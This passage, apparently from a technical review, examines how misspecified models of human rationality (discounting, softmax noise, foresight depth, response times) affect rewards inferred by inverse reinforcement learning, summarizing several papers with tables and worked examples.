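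For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a softmax agent and kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried their second algorithm without the optimal start, and with alternating rather than joint updates of the planner and reward. Finally, they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation for an optimal demonstrator, smoothed slightly so that gradient descent would work.

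### Prediction and reward side by side

Shah and colleagues' appendix reports reward quality and prediction accuracy in separate tables, which the table below combines. To score a reward, they planned optimally with it and measured the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. To score prediction, they moved the walls, kept the rewards, and counted how often the inferred planner and reward gave the demonstrator's action. The averages cover all twelve demonstrators, and the prediction averages are calculated from the individual results.

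| Method | Prediction, optimal demonstrator | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Prediction, average | Reward, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes optimality | 61.3% | 87.3% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 59.8% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Joint training, optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% | 61.2% | 86.4% |
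| Alternating training, optimal start | 62.8% | 86.2% | 60.6% | 85.0% |
| Joint training, no optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% | 69.1% | 2.6% |
| Alternating training, no optimal start | 63.0% | −4.2% | 61.0% | −3.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% | 24.1% | 71.9% |

Joint training without the optimal start predicted best for all twelve demonstrators, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner inferred the best reward even though its predictions were by far the worst. Someone who chose a method by its accuracy in new grids would therefore pick the one whose reward earned 2.6% of the attainable value.

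The two versions with alternating training support the same point without a trade-off. They differ by 0.2 percentage points in prediction for the optimal demonstrator, and by 90 points in reward.

The exact planner's low accuracy partly reflects ties. If the goal lies three squares up and three to the right, going up and going right are usually equally good. A planner that goes right when the demonstrator goes up still reaches the goal just as quickly, but its prediction is counted as wrong. A network can learn which of the tied moves a demonstrator tends to make, and this improves accuracy without revealing anything about the reward. Ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Random guessing among five actions would be right 20% of the time, so 25.7% is very low for a planner with nearly the right reward.

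Ties can't explain the rewards that earned 2.6%, because that score doesn't depend on matching actions. Perhaps the jointly trained reward encoded the goal in a way that only the planner trained with it could decode. That planner network could, for example, learn to treat an arbitrary pattern of numbers as a sign that the goal is in the upper left corner. The reward and its planner would then predict well together even after the walls moved, but an ordinary planner would treat the numbers as actual rewards and go somewhere else.

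Some details fit this interpretation. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, 2.6% with an uncertainty of 3.7, which suggests that these rewards gave an ordinary planner no information about the individual demonstrator. If the network had simply learned a reward with the sign reversed and a planner that minimizes it, the ordinary planner would probably have gone to the most harmful squares and received a strongly negative score. But Shah and colleagues didn't test what the network had encoded, so other explanations remain possible.

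Starting near optimality prevented this failure, even though another pair predicted about 9 points better. Training from that start didn't reach the other pair, but a stronger optimizer or much longer training might have moved closer to it and lost the good reward. This risk is speculative, but it arises because the method relies on a starting point instead of a lasting constraint.

### How much learning the bias helped

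Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner beats assuming the wrong one, but that the benefit is dwarfed by what is lost in replacing exact planning with a network. Splitting the reward scores by whether the demonstrator was noisy gives a more specific picture:

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
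| Network that assumes softmax noise | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Joint training, optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% |

For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality, even though five of these demonstrators had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and a method only needs to identify that square to do well. The task is therefore a poor test of whether a method can correct for bias.

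The learned planner's advantage came from noisy demonstrators. When the demonstrator was optimal apart from softmax noise, the exact planner, which assumed an optimal demonstrator, earned only 8.7%, while joint training with an optimal start earned 91.3%. The exact planner was better when its assumption about noise was roughly right and much worse when it was wrong. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well in both cases, but the experiment didn't include one.

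Learning from known rewards earned 98.5% for naive noisy hyperbolic discounters and 98.8% for sophisticated ones, while joint training with an optimal start earned 75.8% and 77.0%. For these biased and noisy demonstrators, knowing some rewards helped more than assuming that they were close to optimal. But 7,000 complete policies with known rewards is far more than anyone could collect from a real person. Shah and colleagues also point out that people may plan differently in different kinds of task, which would undermine both algorithms.

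### Foresight that varies with the situation

A model can be much more flexible than one with a single bias parameter without learning an entire planner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let only the depth of planning vary. They studied two video-game tasks. In one, 52 people tried to cross roads on foot within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

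Kim and colleagues built on adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator learns to tell people's actions from the policy's. It contains the reward, which rises for actions that people take more often than the policy does. The policy learns to collect that reward, which makes its actions harder to tell from a person's. Kim and colleagues trained four policies on one shared reward. In the pedestrian task, the four policies explicitly counted the rewards of the next 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps respectively, and used a learned estimate, called a critic, for later rewards. Another network, the router, then chose how to mix the four policies in each state.

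The table gives results on maps and traffic scenarios that Kim and colleagues kept out of training, averaged over training runs:

| Model | Log loss, pedestrian | Accuracy, pedestrian | Log loss, highway | Accuracy, highway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 15.67 | 0.549 | 4.42 | 0.629 |
| One depth throughout | 2.11 | 0.610 | 2.68 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 1.66 | 0.617 | 1.74 | 0.675 |
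| Mix of depths that varies by state | 1.58 | 0.647 | 1.51 | 0.718 |
| Pure imitation, no reward | 0.95 | 0.689 | 0.62 | 0.794 |

The fall in log loss from 15.67 to 1.58 mostly reflects how badly the standard model does. Giving each of the five actions the same probability would score 1.61. The standard model scores so much worse because it often gives the wrong action almost all the probability. Its average log loss corresponds to a probability of about one in six million for the action the person took. Using one of the four policies on its own removes 96% of the gap between the standard model and the full one. Letting the mix vary by state, rather than fixing it for each episode, accounts for only 0.08 of the 14.09 drop, but about a third of the gain in accuracy.

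Pure imitation, which learns actions directly without inferring a reward, predicted best in both tasks. On the highway, people left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out moments, so always predicting no action is as accurate as pure imitation and more accurate than any of the reward-learning models.

### What the better fit implies about the reward

The varying depth couldn't have improved the inferred reward, because Kim and colleagues froze the reward and the four policies before fitting the router. While the reward was still changing, all four policies had equal weight. The three middle rows of the table therefore share the same reward and differ only in how the policies are combined. This schedule prevents the router from distorting the reward, but it also means that the router's gains are not evidence about the reward.

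Kim and colleagues also tried training the router together with the reward, and accuracy on the pedestrian data used for fitting fell from 0.768 to 0.726. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, fitting everything together gave the best predictions. The two methods differ in many ways, including how freely the planner can change, so the results don't contradict each other.

To check the reward, Kim and colleagues compared it with the reward from standard adversarial IRL. For the average pedestrian participant, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 across states and actions. Retraining each method from a different random start gave correlations between runs of about 0.80 for the new method and 0.85 for the standard one. The two methods therefore agree almost as well as two runs of the new one. On the highway, the correlation between the two methods was about 0.86, similar to the correlation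 between runs.

This shows that the reward is fairly stable when the model of planning changes, but not that it is right. Both methods learn from the same people with similar discriminators, so they could make the same mistake. Resembling the standard reward is a good sign only if the standard reward was already good, and in that case varying the depth wasn't needed to find it.

Two rewards can also be highly correlated but disagree about which action is better. Suppose one reward gives waiting and walking the values 0 and 1 in one state, and 10 and 11 in another, while a second reward swaps the two values within each state. The rewards rank the actions in opposite order in both states, yet their correlation is 0.98, because most of the variation is between states. Kim and colleagues did compare the two actions more directly. They sorted the pedestrian states into ten groups by location and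 distance from cars, and both rewards favored walking forward over waiting in every group.

In six of those groups, people waited more often than they walked forward. Under the model, they valued going forward and waited because of how they planned. But they might have waited because they disliked passing close to cars, in which case waiting reflected what they valued. As in the walk past the donut shop, either explanation could account for the behavior, and accuracy on new maps doesn't show which is right.

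The game's scoring rule could have provided a partial check on the learned reward. In the pedestrian task, people earned 5 points per unit of progress and 50 per second left at the end, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the car's color. They received a small payment based on their score. They may have cared about other things, so the rule isn't a perfect record of their values, but it is much closer to one than another model's output is. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the learned reward with the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues describe the learned reward as a summary of each person's behavior within one environment, and explicitly decline to treat it as the true reward.

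During training, Kim and colleagues also supplemented the learned reward with a bonus for finishing the pedestrian task and penalties for collisions and running out of time. The standard method received the same additions, so the comparison is fair. But the simulated pedestrians avoid cars partly because of penalties the researchers chose, not only because of values inferred from the participants.

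### Whether the inferred depth measures foresight

The depth is also open to interpretation. Kim and colleagues show that if each critic were perfectly accurate, all four policies would receive the same learning signal on average. The policies therefore differ because the critics are imperfect, and a large depth means training relied more on observed rewards than on the critic's estimates. The depth may resemble human foresight, but it isn't a strict limit on how far ahead anyone looked.

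Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires as independent evidence. In the pedestrian task, people whose depth varied more between situations reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). Controlling for how well they played weakened this to −0.23 (p = 0.108). Kim and colleagues then simulated people who used the same mix of depths in every situation, and the variation inferred from the simulated data still had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. The original result could therefore come from differences in people's usual depth, and doesn't show that anxiety is related to variation between situations.

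The correlation between impulsivity and the change in a person's inferred depth when a car was near was −0.18 on the road crossing (p = 0.21) and +0.29 on the highway (p = 0.048). Kim and colleagues interpret both results as more impulsive people showing a stronger version of the average response, since average inferred depth fell near cars on the road crossing and rose on the highway. On the highway, however, people's rankings on this measure differed considerably between training runs, with correlations averaging only 0.20.

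Noise that depends on the situation could produce a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if people's choices became more random near a car, the model's estimate of depth could change even though their foresight stayed the same. They suggest testing the measure by changing foresight directly, for example by putting the same person under time pressure.

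## Does a better model of behavior give a better reward?

Researchers who model foresight, habits and other biases usually assume that a rationality model closer to real behavior will yield an inferred reward closer to the true one. Some have proved a version of this assumption, while others have proved that arbitrarily small errors in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. These results are compatible because they measure closeness differently and allow different sets of rewards. None of them covers the case where the researcher fits the rationality model and the reward together.

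### A tiny error that misleads completely

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results on both sides of this question. They measure a rationality model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behavior, which is how much lower the model's average log-likelihood per choice is than that of the person's true choice probabilities. It is zero for a perfect model. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

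The pessimistic result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards exceeds half of its largest possible value. This holds even though each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take in the state where it was observed.

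In their example, the action is a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are more valuable when a parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner sees a single choice of 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with a θ near 0 greatly overrate an interval next to 1 that is a trillionth wide, and choose from it a billion times as often as the model predicts. They still choose from it only about once in 1,700 times, and the KL divergence between their behavior and the model's predictions is about 0.011. The learner infers the wrong θ because its only observation was one of these rare choices.

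Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the construction places the person's errors at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

### When the reward error has a limit

Their optimistic result needs two conditions. One is that a single reward fits best. The other is strong log-concavity: as the reward parameters change, the log-probability of every action must curve downward at a rate of at least some constant c. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. Under these conditions, the expected squared error satisfies

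‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL

where θ̂ is the inferred reward and θ* the true one. The KL divergence is averaged over the states the person visits, and it compares the person with the model's predictions under the true reward.

Suppose we have unlimited data. Because θ̂ is the best fit and the log-likelihood curves downward, moving from θ̂ to θ* lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The fit at θ* falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence, and θ̂ can't fit better than perfectly, so the drop is at most the KL divergence.

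The strength of this guarantee depends on c. In a softmax model with one weight and two options, if the person takes the better option 90% of the time, c is about 0.09, and a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the weight to about 0.47. At 99%, c is about 0.01 and the limit rises to 1.4, because very consistent choices reveal which option someone prefers but give little information about how strongly they prefer it.

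Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If the assumed discount factor is γ̂ and the person's is γ, then

KL ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. A model that guessed at random among the five actions would have a KL divergence of at most 1.61, so here the formula guarantees nothing useful.

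Hong and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, refining the model will "monotonically improve" the reward. That goes further than their theorem, which only limits the error, because the limit can fall while the error rises. Suppose a diner values the vegetarian dish at 1 more than the meat dish and follows the softmax rule with β = 1, except that they favor whichever dish is at the top of the menu. This adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the vegetarian dish at lunch, when it is listed first, and subtracts 0.5 at dinner, when the meat dish is listed first.

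| Rationality model | KL divergence under the true reward | Inferred value of the vegetarian dish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the menu | 0.024 | 0.94 |
| Includes the lunch effect only | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Includes both effects | 0 | 1 |

The model that doesn't account for the menu has two errors that almost cancel. Correcting one of them makes the model fit the diner's behavior better but makes the inferred reward less accurate.

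### Simulated mistakes and human ones

Hong and colleagues tested whether a better model of behavior gives a better reward in three small grid worlds. A simulated person could try to get past lava to a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1. The learner had to infer the goal's value, choosing among 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the person either underestimated this or discounted the future too steeply. In all three worlds, the reward error was small when the KL divergence between the learner's model of the person and the person's actual behavior was small.

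The pattern was the same in a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A network trained to imitate them served as a proxy for the true human policy. The assumed model was a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot. As the network's share rose, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell.

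This is encouraging, but the test is favorable. Every mixture lies on a direct path from the wrong model to the right one, so no step can correct one mistake while leaving another that had been offsetting it. Researchers who have to guess at people's biases don't know the right model, so their changes could do that.

### The right bias with the wrong strength

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied models that are wrong in a more realistic way. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an exaggerated sense of control, each of adjustable strength. The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate rewards. After watching up to 30 steps, the learner calculated the exact probability of each candidate.

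The learner's score is its log loss on the true reward, not on behavior. Treating all 64 candidate rewards as equally likely would score 4.16. When the person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed softmax choice with β = 10, the learner could score worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength worked better than assuming softmax in many cases, though not all. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps, also did less harm than assuming softmax.

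A correct model doesn't guarantee a good reward either, because people with different values may behave alike. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and the learner knew this number:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss on the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from using the inferred reward |
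| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four rewards scores 1.386. The most far-sighted driver's score is close to that, so its behavior revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged between two cars whatever the reward was, while the short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The last two columns, which come from a method that returns a single estimate, also differ on which reward is best, since planning three steps ahead gave more accurate weights than planning five but a lower return.

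### Why a slightly wrong model can reverse the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the distance between parameters as a measure of reward error, because two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite order. They also object that many rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid example where it fails, in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

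The alternative is a STARC distance. The calculation starts with all the versions of a reward that differ only by shaping or by average-preserving shifts among an action's outcomes. It takes the numerically smallest version and scales it to length 1, does the same for the other reward, then halves the distance between the two results. The STARC distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, whose scaled versions are at right angles. The worst possible regret, scaled by the gap between the best and worst policy, always lies between two fixed multiples of this distance.

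This is a strict standard. In a single choice among three options, rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are 0.5 apart, even though the first option is best under both.

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model ε-robust to the person's true model if every reward that the learner could infer from unlimited data is within ε of the true reward. The assumed model must also be able to produce any behavior that the true model produces, and the inferred reward must be within ε of the true reward when the assumed model is correct.

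For softmax, a wrong β passes this test with zero error, even if the true β depends on the person's reward. A wrong discount factor fails for every ε below 0.5, however small the mistake, if actions affect what happens next and any reward is possible. The same holds for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give roughly the right optimal policies, but the later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

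A version of their example with slippery ground shows where the 0.5 comes from. Two people believe that trying to go right is equally likely to move them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The first person gets a reward of 1 for any movement to the right. The second gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Movement to the left has the opposite rewards for both. Each expects an average reward of 1 from trying to go right, so they behave identically.

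The ground is actually firm, and nobody slips. On firm ground, going right is worth 1 to the first person and −1 to the second, and the distance between their rewards is 1. A learner who assumes that both know the ground is firm will infer the same reward for both, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from one of the true ones. If the two people expected to slip on only 1% of steps, the same problem would arise with a diagonal reward of 199 instead of 2.

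A wrong discount factor works similarly. Suppose someone can take a detour that brings one reward now and another a step later, while going straight home is worth 0. The person discounts by 0.94 per step, and the researcher assumes 0.95. With β fixed at 1, the choices show that the detour is worth 1 to the person, so any reward that gives it a value of 1 under the assumed discount factor fits perfectly:

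| Reward | Now | One step later | Value at 0.95 (assumed) | Value at 0.94 (true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | −8.4 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Inferred, moderate | −8.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Inferred, extreme | −189 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The choice between a moderate and an extreme reward would be harmless if the discount factor were correct, but with the wrong discount factor, the extreme reward makes the detour look like a mistake.

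Skalse and Abate also proved that under any continuous rationality model, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward. At β = 1, someone who values cycling 0.001 more than taking the train will cycle 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will cycle 49.975%. Requiring rewards to have a certain length doesn't help, since shaping can provide that length without affecting behavior.

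In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof establishes a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. The mistake may also do little harm. If the true β is 1, acting on the reversed preference loses only 0.001 per trip, and the STARC distance is large only because it rescales both rewards. But if the true β is 0.001, the same choices come from a person who values cycling 1 more than the alternative and usually can't act on that preference.

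### Which rewards, and which kind of closeness

The extreme rewards in these examples explain much of the disagreement. In the detour example, the error in the detour's value is 0.01 times the later reward, so limiting the size of rewards also limits this error. Hong and colleagues assume such a limit and that only one reward fits best. In their experiments the learner inferred a single number, and in Chan and colleagues' main tests it chose from 64 options, so neither learner could have returned anything like −189 and 200. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward can remove their negative results. For example, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal.

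Restricting the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Both sides assume that it does, so their dispute is about people whose values the researcher's reward can express. Neither the bound nor the robustness theorems cover the case where that reward is missing a feature.

The two sides also measure a model's error differently. Hong and colleagues compare predictions under the true reward, while Skalse and Abate compare parameters in their discount theorem. A small error in a parameter does not always produce a small error in behavior. A discount factor that is off by 0.01 barely changes the predictions for someone with moderate rewards, but it changes the value of the detour by 2 for someone whose later reward is 200.

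Skalse and Abate's general theorem shows that a softmax model is safe exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward, as measured by STARC distance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that a nearby reward explains the expert's behavior. It proves that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as that nearby reward would, apart from error due to limited data. A wrong β meets this assumption if the rescaled reward stays within the allowed size.

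*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) supports the premise that a better model of behavior gives a better reward when the model's errors are about beliefs. It covers rewards learned from comparisons when part of the state is hidden and the learner's model of beliefs about that part is inexact. With suitable regularization, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the average belief error, so reducing that error by a factor of 100 reduces the bias by a factor of about 10. The proof takes the belief model's accuracy as given.

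### Fitting the model and the reward together

In all of these theorems, the rationality model is in place before the learner infers the reward. The driver who chooses between a quick route and a scenic one shows why this matters. On gray days the quick route saves 1, the scenery is worth 0.75, and the driver's β is 2. This time, suppose the researcher has recorded the scenery and wants to infer its value, but isn't sure of β on gray days. The table assumes unlimited data:

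| β assumed on gray days | Inferred value of the scenery | KL divergence under the true reward | Log loss under the inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.663 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.663 |

The premise holds here, since the KL divergence falls and the inferred value approaches 0.75 as the assumed β approaches the true one. But the log loss is the same in every row, so fitting β and the scenery together gives no reason to prefer the bottom row. The KL divergence would identify that row, but calculating it requires the true reward.

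Hong and colleagues' theorem sets no limit on the error even if β is treated as one more parameter, because the likelihood is the same for every combination in the table, which makes c 0. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless doesn't apply either, because it assumes a single β for all situations, and here the researcher can adjust β for gray days alone.

Even when the fits differ, the best-fitting model may have a bad reward. Shah and colleagues' most accurate predictor inferred rewards that were almost worthless. To choose the bottom row, the researcher needs evidence about β that doesn't depend on the value of the scenery.

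## Measuring rationality separately from the reward

Independent evidence that the driver's β is 2 on gray days would settle how much the driver values the scenery. It would also help a researcher who had never recorded the scenery. With β held at 2, the time-only reward predicts that the driver takes the quick route 88% of the time, when the actual figure is 62%, and its log loss on gray days is 0.882 instead of 0.663. The researcher could then see that the model fits poorly, though not what it is missing.

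### Calibration tasks

In a calibration task, the researcher tells people which reward to pursue and observes how well they pursue it. Because the reward is known, their behavior can be used to fit the rationality model alone. Shah and colleagues trained a whole planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted only the rationality level, β, and needed 20 responses.

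They used a 10×10 grid with tiles of four colors and a goal in one corner. A reward gave each color a value, and the four values always formed a vector of length 1. People could give demonstrations, compare two paths, or watch a robot follow a path and choose when to stop it. The procedure had three steps:

1. Assign the person four random rewards and collect five responses to each.
2. Find the β that makes these 20 responses most likely.
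3. Hold that β fixed, collect five responses to an unknown reward, and infer it from among 1,000 candidates.

Ghosal and colleagues then planned with the inferred reward and measured regret on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. For comparison, they repeated the inference with a default β of 1 and with the true β.

When the simulated people followed the softmax rule, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average and led to nearly the same regret as the true β. The default β did much worse when people were noisier than it implied. When they were more consistent, the inferred color values were less accurate but regret barely rose.

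### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. The most useful is that, under the true reward, a person's mistake has a probability of at most exp(−β̂·g), where β̂ is the assumed β and g is the reward lost through the mistake. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options and loses 0.5. That choice has a probability of 0.38 if β̂ is 1, but only 0.007 if β̂ is 10. With β̂ at 10, a single mistake can therefore almost rule out the true reward.

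Another proposition is that a higher β̂ makes the learner more confident. At β̂ = 0, responses don't change the learner's beliefs, and as β̂ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best. The proof compares only these extremes, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily between them.

The remaining proposition, that if the person is optimal, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones for any β̂, isn't true in general. If it were, a low β̂ would be very safe. Suppose someone who values blue at 0.8 and red at 0.6 picks a blue tile over a red one. A reward of 1 for blue and 0 for red also has length 1, and it fits the choice better at every positive β̂ because it puts blue further ahead. But it would wrongly favor one blue tile over two red ones. The simulations still support guessing β̂ low rather than high, as do those of Bajgar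 and colleagues.

### When the person has a systematic bias

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three kinds of bias: short-sightedness, a focus on the most intense moment of a path, and optimism or pessimism about what would happen. The learner still assumed softmax choice and could adjust only β.

With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 is too small to be meaningful. Part of the benefit of fitting β came from avoiding overconfidence. For short-sighted people, the gap in regret between the default and fitted β narrowed when the default was lowered from 1 to 0.5 and widened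 when it was raised to 5.

A learner with a fitted β can do worse than one that knows the person's bias, even when the fitted β is stable across rewards and the softmax rule fits the biased behavior well. Ghosal and colleagues found this for severely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, using exact calculations instead of samples. The fitted value, β̂, hardly varied between rewards, and the KL divergence from the biased behavior was close to 0. But the candidate rewards all fitted about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one from the behavior.

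Suppose one path crosses a blue tile and then a red one, another crosses the same tiles in reverse, and blue is worth 0.5 more than red. A person with a discount factor of 0.1 cares mostly about the first tile, so the blue-first path is worth 0.45 more to them, and at β = 1 they take it 61% of the time. A softmax model without discounting values the paths equally and predicts 50%. The fit is good, with a KL divergence of only 0.025, but the model makes the same prediction whatever the colors are worth. Fitting it to the person's choices therefore gives no information about the colors' values, although someone who knew about the bias could infer a preference for blue from the same choices.

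Extreme optimism also made the rewards hard to tell apart, but in that case none of them fitted well. For people who focused on intense moments, β̂ was stable at every strength of the bias, including those where the method did not work well enough.

### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people, assigned each of them five rewards, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward. They inferred each reward using a β fitted on the other four. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each color.

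Fitting β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost optimally. The clearest improvement (p = 0.0001) came when the learner could choose which kind of response to request, because that choice depends on which kind is more reliable. The tests appear to treat the 35 trials as independent although they came from seven people, so these p-values are probably too small.

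### Repeating the same choice

Asking someone the same question twice can reveal how random their choices are, even if their reward is unknown. The office worker who takes the short aisle 77% of the time may be careless, or may be careful and avoid wet floors. On two walks under identical conditions, the careless worker would choose different aisles 35% of the time, and the careful one only 9.5%.

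Such disagreement limits how much of the behavior can count as random, but it doesn't determine β. The driver would switch routes between two identical gray days 47% of the time whether the cause was a taste for scenery or carelessness. Someone with a systematic bias might also make the same mistake every time and so look perfectly rational.

The repeated situations also have to match in the features that the researcher forgot. If the floor is dry on one walk and wet on the next, the careful worker looks random. People may also remember their previous answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) assumes that answers to a repeated question are independent, and also uses the time each answer took.

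### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a choice as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate v, the difference in reward, and the person decides when it reaches +b or −b. A cautious person has a large b. The model predicts

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b·v))

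mean decision time = (b/v)·tanh(b·v)

The first formula is the softmax rule with β = 2b, so we can infer only the product b·v from choices alone. But if we score the two options +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/b. We can then find b and v from the product and the ratio.

The table applies this to the driver's gray days:

| Explanation | Lead of quick route (v) | Caution (b) | Noise in the evidence | Takes quick route | Mean time |
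| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the scenery | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Decides hastily | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.06 |
| Is distracted but careful | 1 | 4 | 4 | 62% | 0.98 |

Response times easily rule out haste, since a hasty driver would decide 16 times as fast, but they can't rule out distraction. This is because the choices and times stay the same if drift, caution and noise all grow by the same factor. The papers that use this model avoid the problem by setting the noise to 1 everywhere. But if gray weather makes the evidence noisier and the driver compensates by being more careful, the researcher will mistake this for a taste for scenery.

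Response times help most when preferences are strong. With b = 1, doubling v from 2 to 4 raises the probability of choosing the better option only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but halves the mean response time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when using choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are added. If every question has the same v, their formulas imply that a choice-only method needs about 7 times as many responses at v = 2, and about 190 times as many at v = 4, as a method that also uses response times. Their experiments, including one on preferences between images, used response times simulated from the same model.

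In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume less by using only the order of response times and comparing times only within similar groups, such as answers from one person. In simulations, their method performed as well as a choice-only method while using 61–83% as much data. They warn that individual speed and task complexity also affect response times.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested whether real response times help recover a group's average preferences from anonymous answers. They used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum now and $10 later. With 5,000 answers, using response times reduced the angle between the estimated and target weights from 6–7 degrees to about 4 (cosine similarity rose from 0.993–0.994 to about 0.998). But they calculated the target by fitting each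 person's choices separately, so it isn't an independent record of what those people valued.

Their method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If caution varies in ways that nobody recorded, the estimated caution converges to that of the least cautious person in the group. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating caution separately for each kind of task or group of people, which helps if caution varies by task or group. Reading time is another problem, because a long answer takes longer to read however strongly someone prefers it. A constant delay is fairly easy to correct for, but delays that vary between people or questions are harder.

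### Keeping the reward from changing the rationality model

Suppose a researcher has calibration choices C and target choices T, made under an unknown reward R. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses both sets to learn β:

p(β, R | C, T) = p(R | β, T) · p(β | C, T)

where p(β | C, T) ∝ p(β | C) · p(T | β)

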